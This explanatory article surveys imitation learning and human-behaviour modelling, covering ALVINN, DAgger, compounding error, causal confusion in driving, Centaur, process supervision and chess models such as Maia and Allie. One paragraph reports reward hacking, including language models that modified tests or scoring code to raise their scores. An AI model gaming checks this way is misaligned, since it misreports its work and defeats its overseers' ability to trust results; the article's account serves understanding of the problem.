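# Training models to match human behaviour: imitating actions, modelling people in general, and supervising reasoning steps

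## What it means to match human behaviour

Most AI systems are built to meet an outside standard, such as winning a game or giving the right answer. A smaller line of work trains models to do what people do, including making mistakes. One reason is that people can demonstrate skills that nobody knows how to write down as rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. A model that makes the choices people make could also stand in for them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) mentions simulated patients for psychiatrists to practise on and forecasts of how a population would respond to a new policy. AI safety researchers also hope that a system that works through a problem in steps a person would recognise and endorse will be easier to supervise than one that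 only gives answers.

### Level, actions and process

"Matching" a person can mean three things, from loosest to strictest. A system can match the person's overall performance, by getting the same share of questions right or winning the same share of games. It can match their individual actions, by doing what the person did on each occasion. Or it can match the process that produces those actions, meaning whatever the person perceived, remembered and worked out on the way.

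Matching people's overall performance is little evidence that a model matches their individual decisions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a person and a machine with the same accuracy may decide very differently on particular cases, and that a chess engine weakened to a beginner's strength may not play the moves a beginner would.

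Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this gap for the image-recognition networks of the time. People and networks sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, and the researchers counted how often a person and a network were both right or both wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance. On silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and networks 54%, so a typical pair would agree on 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46, or 52%, of the pictures even if their errors were unrelated. Their measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the difference by one minus the expected agreement. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and networks agreed with other networks even more. Although people and networks were about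 equally accurate on ordinary photographs, the consistency between them was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In supervised learning, the data pair each input with the output the model should produce, and training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the given ones. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions without being given the right output, the results are scored with a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains the difference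 by whether a human expert demonstrates the behaviour or grades it.

A demonstration is a record of what a person or program did in a given situation. To collect one for a robot, a person may steer the robot with a joystick while a computer records the state of the surroundings and the action at each moment. Training turns these records into a policy, which is a rule that maps a situation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The policy is now usually a neural network. Santana notes that recording requires no access to how the expert decides. This is convenient, but it means the data don't include the expert's decision process.

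A reward is usually a stand-in for what the designers want, and a model can earn a high reward in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups and never completed the course. Language models hack rewards in more elaborate ways. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes models that modified the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score. When a goal is hard to define, designers can use demonstrations instead of writing a reward.

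Several of the methods start from a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Post-training is the later stage, which uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences.

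A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Users originally prompted models to write one with "Let's think step by step", but reasoning models learn to do so in post-training.

### Three families of method

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to copy actions. Engineers collect demonstrations of one task, such as steering a car, and use supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrated action from the situation. If the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, training reduces the squared difference between the policy's value and the person's. If the action is a choice from a list, training raises the probability the policy assigns to the person's choice. Santana notes that this method assumes that the expert acts well, so the recorded action is the right one, and that the recorded pairs of situation and action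 are independent, although in reality one action leads to the next situation. Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents.

A human-behaviour model has the wider target of predicting what people do across many tasks, whether or not they are good at them. The data come from psychology experiments. Researchers write out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, options, choices and feedback, and train one model on all the transcripts. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model this way in *Centaur*. They computed the loss only on the tokens that recorded human responses, so the model was trained to predict those responses and not the wording of the instructions.

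Other methods focus on the steps between a question and its answer. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback on the final result only, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses chess to explain the attraction. A player who knows only that they lost can't tell which moves were bad, but could if every move were graded. In some of these methods, the model learns to copy steps it is given. For instance, it may learn to reproduce the stages of a program's search through a maze before making its own move. In others, the model writes its own steps, and a person or a second model grades each one. Step-by-step feedback demands more of the grader. In CeSIA's example of computer chip design, measuring a finished chip's power consumption is easy, but judging the design procedure takes detailed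 expert knowledge.

### Scoring a prediction

Researchers in this field usually score a model by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines and picks the left one, to which one model had given a probability of 0.6 and another 0.9. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the models score −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Lower is better, and a score of 0 means the model was certain and right. Counting correct guesses would not separate these two models, because both favoured the left machine.

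Over a whole experiment researchers average the score. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), an evaluation of Centaur, gives the formula for T trials, which written out is

mean NLL = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice on the first trial, and so on. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k options scores ln k, a yardstick that *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) prints beside its results. That comes to 0.69 nats for two options and 1.39 for four.

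A confident prediction is penalised heavily when it is wrong. If the participant had picked the right-hand machine, the cautious model would have scored −ln 0.4 = 0.92 and the confident one −ln 0.1 = 2.30. This matters because the same person, given the same choice twice, will often choose differently. Suppose people in some situation pick the left machine 70% of the time, and nothing indicates when they will pick the other one. The average scores are then as follows.

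| Probability the model gives to "left" | Average score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | infinite |

A model scores best when its probabilities equal the real frequencies. The model that says 0.9 correctly identifies the more common choice but still scores worse than a 50/50 guess. Even the best possible model cannot get below 0.61 here, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing and other models score on the same task.

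Reproducing the spread of choices also matters when the model acts, because a model that favours the most common choices can outperform the people it imitates. Chess players make different mistakes, so the move that most players would choose in a position can be better than the move a typical player makes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate recorded games, then sampled its moves at low temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest moves. The model sometimes played better than every player in its data. This is useful if the goal is strong chess, but not if the model is meant to stand in for those players.

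The spread in people's choices also has a structure that single-trial frequencies don't capture. If half of all participants pick left on all ten trials and half pick right, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each option on every trial matches the overall frequencies exactly and has a log loss of 0.69 per choice. A model that assigns 0.5 on the first trial and then predicts that the participant will repeat that choice has a loss of 0.69 on the first trial and about 0 on the other nine, an average of 0.07. If the first model were used to generate choices, it would produce participants who switch between left and right, which nobody in the data does.

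### Why matching actions does not settle the process

Two devices can give the same products by different methods. One is a lookup table with the product of every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 99, which makes 9,801 entries. The other does column multiplication, as taught in school. For 47 × 36, the table returns its stored entry, 1,692. The column routine works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410 and adds them, which also gives 1,692. An examiner could test all 9,801 problems in the table and find no difference between the devices' answers. For 123 × 45, the column routine returns 5,535, but the table has no entry.

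Rogero cites a study in which Zech and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models learned to recognise which scans came from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and they performed much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Mistakes can reveal how an answer was produced when correct answers do not. A pupil who multiplies 47 × 36 in columns but forgets to carry gets 242 and 1,210 for the two lines, and so 1,452. A misprint in a table could produce any wrong number, so the same slip on problem after problem is good evidence that the pupil is using columns. Error consistency relies on this reasoning, but similar output is only necessary for a similar strategy, not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort lists in different ways but always return the same output, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart.

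### Four kinds of evidence

The most common evidence that a model matches human behaviour is that it predicts the choices of people left out of its training data. Binz and colleagues, for example, trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10%. This tests individual actions directly, but the model predicts one choice at a time, and before each prediction the testers show it what the participant did on the earlier trials. If someone has picked left nine times, a model can predict a tenth without representing any reason for the choice.

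Open-loop generation takes that help away. The model produces a whole sequence of behaviour from its own earlier outputs, and researchers check whether the result looks like a person's. Binz and colleagues consider this a much stronger test. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, likewise treat good prediction as necessary but not sufficient: they ran simulated participants through published experiments and asked whether each effect in the original paper reappeared, in the same direction and statistically significant. For a robot or a car the test is unavoidable. Low imitation error does not guarantee success once a policy runs by itself, as *Physical AI* warns, because the policy may reach situations that the demonstrations never covered. When small mistakes lead there and breed larger ones, engineers speak of compounding error. (They also call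 this way of running a policy "closed-loop", since the surroundings respond to each action, so the psychologists' "open-loop" and the engineers' "closed-loop" both describe a model living with the consequences of its own output.)

Testing behaviour under changed conditions exposed the lookup table. Researchers put the model in out-of-distribution situations, meaning ones unlike its training data, such as the same task with a new story or an extra option. Geirhos and colleagues defend artificial inputs by pointing to neuroscience, where bar-like patterns not found in nature helped reveal how cells in the visual system respond. A change is informative only if the rival processes would respond to it differently, so finding one requires some idea of what those processes are.

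Finally, researchers can inspect the model's internal values while it works. Binz and Schulz built their model from memory mechanisms that psychologists had already proposed, so its internal values include a learning rate and a rate of forgetting. They could check whether these rise and fall as theories of human learning predict. For Centaur, Binz and colleagues tested how well the model's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the same task. Researchers can also intervene by changing something inside the model and observing the output. This gives stronger evidence than inspection, because a model can contain a quantity without using it. For example, if disabling the carrying step in a multiplying machine changes its answer for 47 × 36 from 1,692 to 1,452, the machine was using that step.

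## Steering a car from recorded human driving

Steering suits behavioural cloning because a camera can record the road ahead and a sensor can record how far the driver turns the wheel. An early system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), learned to drive a van after about five minutes of human driving. Recordings of a good driver contain almost no examples of recovering from mistakes, a weakness of the method that ALVINN ran into and researchers have studied ever since.

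### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau developed ALVINN, a neural network, at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van. He trained the first version on computer-drawn roads instead of recorded human driving because, as he explained in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), it would be hard to collect real images of enough roads in enough conditions. The program he wrote to draw the roads had nearly 200 settings, such as road width and shadow direction. He paired each of the 1,200 training pictures with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The network then steered the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus.

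Drawing artificial roads took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle curves performed poorly on sharp ones. Pomerleau's later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used human demonstrations instead. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the live camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the correct output. After about five minutes, the network could take over. It drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and could handle parts of the road it had not seen in training.

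The network was tiny by today's standards. Its input was a picture of 960 pixels (30 by 32), which fed five intermediate units. Those fed 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. That makes 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 connections. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a smooth hill of activity centred on the correct direction, rather than to switch on only the correct output unit. The target value for a unit at distance d from the correct direction was e^(−d²/10), which is 0.90 one unit away and 0.67 two units away. Two nearly identical views of the road therefore had nearly identical target outputs, which made the task easier to learn. To steer, the computer found the most active output unit and used the direction at the centre of the hill around it.

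Because the person kept the van in the middle of the road, the training images never showed the road from anywhere else. The van sometimes strayed when the network was driving, and the training data had no examples of how to steer back. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. The software also corrected the steering direction for each shift. Fourteen out of every fifteen training examples therefore paired a position the van had not been in with a steering direction the driver had not chosen.

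A long straight stretch of road caused a different problem, because the network would forget how to handle curves and learn to go straight ahead. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 images and trained on all of them at each update. Each new batch of fifteen replaced the ten images on which the network made the smallest errors and five others chosen at random.

Pomerleau also found that the intermediate units had learned to detect painted lines on roads with several lanes, and road edges or road-shaped areas on single-lane roads. These features are sensible things to steer by, but the network learned them because they correlated with the correct steering direction in the data, which did not include what the driver was looking at.

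### The objective

Behavioural cloning can be written as a single formula. Let s₁ to s_N be the recorded situations and a₁ to a_N the actions the demonstrator took in them. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ, and training looks for the values of θ that minimise

L(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ(π_θ(s₁), a₁) + … + ℓ(π_θ(s_N), a_N)],

where ℓ measures the disagreement between the policy and the demonstrator, usually as a squared difference for a steering angle and as a negative log-likelihood for a choice from a list.

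The formula averages over situations that the demonstrator reached, but on the road the policy has to do well in the situations that it reaches itself. These can differ because steering badly changes the policy's next input. In many other uses of supervised learning they are the same, because an error such as mislabelling a photograph of a cat doesn't affect the next input.

### How small mistakes compound

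If the clone steers slightly too far left, the camera soon shows the road from slightly left of centre. The training data contain few such views, so the next steering command is a little less reliable, and the van may move further left, where the views are even less familiar. Each mistake makes another more likely, even if the clone was almost perfect on the recordings.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the probability, averaged over the steps of the demonstrator's own runs, that the policy would choose a different action. Then

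cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²e.

One factor of T arises because the policy can depart from the demonstrator at any of T steps, so the probability that it does so at least once is at most T × e. The other arises because, after the first departure, the policy may go wrong at every remaining step. There are at most T of these, each with a cost of at most 1.

At the 25 images per second that ALVINN processed, a run of T = 1,000 steps is 40 seconds of driving. With an error rate of e = 0.0001, the expected extra cost of the run depends on what follows a mistake and on when mistakes happen.

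| | T = 1,000 | T = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake costs one step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No recovery, mistakes equally likely at every step | 48 | 187 |
| No recovery, all the mistakes fall on the first step | 100 | 400 |

In the last row, an average error rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps amounts to a 10% chance of a mistake at the start that loses all 1,000 steps. The expected loss exactly equals the bound. Doubling the length of the run doubles the expected number of lost steps if mistakes don't compound, and roughly quadruples it if they do.

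In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple linear controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. It learned from screen images paired with a person's joystick positions. The kart could fall off the track, and training on extra laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all much alike, so the extra ones did not teach the controller how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program, and the controller trained to imitate it often got Mario stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of Mario standing next to one.

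### Asking the expert again: DAgger

ALVINN's shifted images worked because the geometry of a road makes it easy to calculate the right correction. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the expert supplies the correction.

1. The expert performs the task, and supervised learning trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the computer records every situation it gets into.
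3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The new examples join the old ones, and supervised learning trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the engineers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

In a variant, the expert drives part of the time in the early rounds, so that the poor initial policies don't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never enter.

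The guarantee replaces T²e with u × T × ε, plus a term that does not grow with T. ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, including those that earlier policies reached by making mistakes. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within about ten steps, u is about 10, and with ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000 the main term is about 1 instead of 100.

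This depends on several assumptions. Mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. Some policy of the chosen type must also imitate the expert well across the whole collection, or ε will be large. The proof requires a loss function with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which the linear controllers in the experiments have but deep neural networks generally don't. The number of rounds the theorem requires also grows at least roughly in proportion to T.

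In practice far fewer rounds were enough. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger kart never fell off the track, while an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. One lap gave around 1,000 examples at five per second, so the expert labelled about 50 minutes of driving. This is easy to do in a video game, but in a real car somebody has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes on a road and say what the right action would have been each time. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner might reach.

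### When plain cloning is enough

For years the T² bound was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that plain cloning can do better than the bound suggests. They studied how the performance of cloning with the logarithmic loss, already common in practice, depends on the number n of recorded runs.

They analyse whole runs instead of single steps. If the demonstrator and the clone start from the same place, they face the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that a run contains any disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. If this probability is small, the clone rarely gets into unfamiliar situations. Foster and colleagues proved that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that for many policies it does not grow with the length of the run. The table above held the error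 rate fixed as the run got longer, but a longer run also contains more examples to learn from, which can compensate for the additional chances to go wrong. The expected loss is at most about R/n times a measure of how complex the set of possible policies is, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, T, so this limit on the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

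The result requires a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, as almost all neural-network policies do. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. The set of possible policies must also include the demonstrator's own, and the demonstrator must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator varies, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of their length, and that in the worst case asking the demonstrator for further labels does not help. Human drivers do vary, so the favourable result fits them poorly. It fits the experiments better, because the demonstrators in the video game and the simulated walking task were trained programs. Performance in those tasks did not get worse as the runs got longer.

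A separate difficulty is that a steering angle can take any value. The proof measures how often the clone's action exactly matches the demonstrator's, which is reasonable for words or chess moves. But a clone that steers 4.01 degrees where the driver steered 4.00 counts as disagreeing, and mismatches like this will occur at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that the probability of an exact match can remain zero even when a learner's average error shrinks towards zero, in which case the proof guarantees nothing.

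Their own result for continuous actions shows that error can grow much faster than T². They constructed a family of control problems in which the error in operation is at least 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrations, leaving aside a constant factor and an upper limit. 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The error grows this fast even though the systems are stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself, and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably.

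Imitation can fail when the recordings do not reveal how the vehicle responds to the controls. Suppose it could respond in either of two ways, and each version of the vehicle has its own expert, whose reactions keep that version steady but would throw the other off course. Both versions are stable without any commands, so a learner could be safe by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating anyone. If it copies the expert's reactions closely, it destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

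The proof covers every method that learns only from the recordings, provided that the resulting policy is smooth and reacts to the current situation alone, with at most a fixed amount of added randomness. It describes a worst case, and in the walking task that Foster and colleagues tested, which also had continuous actions, errors did not grow with the task's length. For systems that are not stable by themselves, Simchowitz and colleagues proved the stronger result that, on some problems, no method of any kind can keep errors from growing exponentially when it learns from ordinary expert recordings. A car's position on the road is unstable in this sense, because a small error in heading carries the car further and further from its lane if the wheel is held still.

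### Action sequences and disturbed demonstrations

Robot engineers were already using two practices that improve behaviour cloning, action chunking and exploratory data collection. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why they help and when each fails.

With action chunking, the policy observes the situation, outputs a short sequence of actions, and executes them all before observing again. In a stable system, the policy's faulty reactions make errors grow, and the system's own stability shrinks them while the policy isn't reacting. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The chunks can be quite short. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a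 tool, success rose sharply when the robot executed somewhat longer sequences. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action did not have this effect.

Chunking relies on the system being stable. The robot arm was stable because the policy only chose target positions, and a separate fast controller moved the arm to them. In a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking performed very badly. By the same logic, chunks of raw steering commands would be a poor choice for a car, and a policy that outputs a path for another controller to follow would be a better candidate.

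Unstable systems require a different way of recording the expert. In noise injection, the machine adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before carrying it out, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. The dataset stores the action the expert intended, without the noise, and also includes undisturbed runs. Zhang and colleagues proved that the error in operation then grows at most in proportion to T, if the system and the policies are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances. The disturbances push the system most strongly in the directions where errors would grow fastest, so the clone learns the most about correcting those errors.

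This serves the same purpose as ALVINN's shifted images, but the corrections come from the expert's behaviour instead of a calculation. It needs only one round of data collection, unlike DAgger, and performed about as well in simulated running tasks. The experts in those tests were again programs. Zhang and colleagues note that uniform random noise may be undesirable in some real applications, such as delicate manipulation by robots. Few drivers would want it added to their steering on a busy road.

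### Braking because the brake light is on

Recovery data would not fix every fault. de Haan and colleagues describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, while the second has the dashboard masked out. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it predicts braking very well in the recordings because the driver usually keeps the pedal down for a while. The first network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so it doesn't brake and the light stays off. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it had to learn to react to the pedestrian.

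De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. The recordings don't reveal the mistake because the light and the braking always occur together in them. In one of their experiments, they displayed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen of the video game Pong. The clone trained with the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the clone trained without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

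They found the same pattern in an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks that also received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on held-out driving than networks without it (0.83 against 0.99). When driving, however, they averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). These averages varied widely, so their exact size means little. The contrast is still informative because the added history did harm even though the training data already included DAgger-style disturbances.

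Pomerleau ran into a small version of this problem in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. The two values were almost always the same, so the network could have scored well by copying the input. To prevent this, he set that input to random values early in training, until the network had learned to use the picture.

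The brake-light network shows that a model can match a person's actions without matching the process behind them. It matches the driver's actions on nearly every recorded frame, but it brakes because of an input that no driver responds to. Withholding the misleading input fixes this case, but engineers often don't know which input is misleading. A policy can also fail because it lacks an input the person had, such as the clock in chess. Another option is to record some of the steps behind an action along with the action.

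De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the right inputs by experiment. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it contains a different policy for every subset. Then they look for the subset that reflects the true causes of the expert's actions. They can either ask the expert about situations where the policies disagree most, which took far fewer questions than DAgger, or let the policies act and see which earn the most reward.

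### Adding rewards to recorded driving

That second option combines human data with a reward. The demonstrations determine what the candidate policies do, and the reward helps choose between them. Reinforcement learning can go further and change the policy itself. Engineers can start from a cloned driver and train it in a simulator to have fewer collisions. As in DAgger, it practises in situations that its own driving leads to, but a person doesn't have to label each one.

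A reward alone does not solve the problem, though, because the learner needs new experience of what its own actions lead to. The negative results of Simchowitz and colleagues also apply to reinforcement learning that uses only the expert's recorded runs, even if it knows the reward for each step. The human data is still needed too, since a reward that only penalised collisions would be highest for a car that never moved. Reinforcement learning has a drawback if the aim is to match people, because it moves the policy away from what drivers do wherever other actions get a higher reward.

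Causal confusion remained unsolved in late 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot control, lists driving policies that receive the car's speed as an input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies that see their own history and learn to repeat their last action. Researchers disagree about the diagnosis, and some attribute these failures to the policy's effect on its own inputs rather than to causal confusion. Each case has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy is still to query the expert while the policy is running, as DAgger does, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

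## Predicting the moves of human chess players

Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, so websites that let people play against a computer have to weaken the program. They usually limit its search depth, the number of moves it looks ahead. In 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that limiting search depth doesn't make a program play more like a person.

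The researchers took positions from games on Lichess, a free chess website, and measured how often a program chose the same move as the human player. This percentage, called move-matching accuracy, has become the standard measure in the field. Lichess gives every player a rating, which goes up after a win and down after a loss. The average is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three games in four. They built a test set of about 500,000 positions for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900.

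They ran 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, each limited to a different search depth from 1 to 15. These matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deeper versions were the best predictors at almost every rating, even for weak players. This suggests that a shallow search doesn't resemble a weak player's thinking. The likely reason is that a shallow search misses what lies beyond its depth limit but very little within it, whereas a beginner may overlook a capture on the very next move.

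Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, can be weakened by stopping its training early. These weaker versions matched up to 46% of human moves, but none matched players of one strength much better than players of another. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

### Nine networks trained on human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained their own program, Maia, by behavioural cloning. They used Leela's type of neural network but trained it on games between people instead of games the program had played against itself. These people often played badly, and Maia had to learn their mistakes too. Chess suits this method better than steering does, because a predicted move either matches the person's or doesn't, and the board shows everything that matters under the rules.

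Players of different strengths choose different moves, so the researchers trained nine networks, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Each network assigns a probability to every move, and Maia predicts the most likely one. Each network did best on players rated close to those it was trained on, with a peak accuracy between about 51% and 53%. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and this matched the best result for Stockfish or Leela. The Maia networks also predicted blunders (serious mistakes) better than Leela did.

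### Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3

Because the nine networks learned separately, their predictions can be erratic from one rating level to the next. In one position, the network for 1300-rated players may predict the right move, the next network up a blunder, and the one after that the right move again, although people usually improve gradually. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) uses one network for all ratings. It includes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which splits its input into tokens and uses attention layers to determine how much each token draws on the others. Maia-2 converts both players' ratings into learned lists of numbers, which alter the attention calculation and so change which features of the board most influence its predictions.

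Tang and colleagues found that, as they raised the rating, the probability of the correct move rose steadily in about 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2. Changing the player's own rating altered up to 22% of Maia-2's predictions, while changing the opponent's altered at most 6%.

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie to predict chess moves the way a language model predicts text. Each of the 1,968 possible moves is a token, and Allie predicts the next one from all the moves so far. The researchers started from the parameters of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained on 91 million games. Allie also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of the others.

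*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, the most recent of these models. Each of the board's 64 squares is a token. An addition to the attention layers lets the network learn the geometry of chess, in which a bishop can travel between two opposite corners in one move even though they are far apart. Maia-3 receives the current position and the seven before it.

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for all their moves.

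| Model | How it represents the game | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Nine networks, using the one closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | One network, given the current position and both ratings | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | The whole game as a sequence of moves | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 64 squares, with the last eight positions | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, matched 53.7% of human moves, more than Maia or Maia-2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-2, because Tang and colleagues trained it on slower games, while Allie and Maia-3 were trained on blitz games. Size does not explain the ranking. Allie has 355 million parameters and Maia-3 has 79 million, and a version of Maia-3 with 5 million still matched 55.4%.

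Information about earlier moves explains part of the improvement. A perfect player would have almost no use for it, since the best move depends on the current position and a few details such as whether castling is still allowed. But people follow plans, and their earlier moves give clues to those plans. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they added the previous seven positions, and hardly at all when they added 24 more. In the driving studies, similar information about the recent past improved predictions but made the driving worse, and accuracy on recorded games would not reveal such a problem in a chess model.

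### Why no model can match every move

Suppose 50% of players with a given rating choose one move in a position, 30% choose another and 20% a third. A model that predicts a single move can be right at most half the time, even if it estimates these percentages exactly. The highest possible accuracy over a test set is the average share of players who choose the most popular move in each position. If 95% of players chose the most popular move in half of the positions (because it is an obvious recapture, say) and 30% did in the other half, the limit would be 62.5%. Tang and colleagues put the limit for predicting human moves far below 100%.

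The true limit on accuracy is hard to measure, because most positions after the opening occur in only one game. It also depends on the model's inputs. Given a player's rating, identity or remaining time, a model can distinguish between groups of players who would choose differently. An accuracy of 57% could be close to the limit for the inputs that Maia-3 receives, or well below it.

Accuracy also ignores the probabilities of all moves except the most likely one. Tang and colleagues therefore also reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the mean negative log-likelihood. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four moves, including the one the player chose, would have a perplexity of 4. Maia-2 scored 4.07 and the best of the original networks scored 4.67. This is a clearer improvement than the difference in their accuracy on a similar test, which was less than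 two percentage points.

### Looking ahead

Human players calculate by imagining a move, the opponent's reply and their own next move, and they may reject an attractive idea because of what they find. Maia predicts a move by processing the position once and outputting probabilities, without looking ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search that explored ten continuations before choosing, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

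That result is consistent with people calculating ahead. A search finds flaws in tempting moves, including many that the human player missed, so it steers the program away from human mistakes. It can help predict the moves of strong players, who miss less. Zhang and colleagues gave Allie a search whose size depends on how long the model expects a person to think, with 50 simulated continuations on average. Overall accuracy hardly changed (55.9% with search, 55.7% without), but it improved for players rated 2300 and above.

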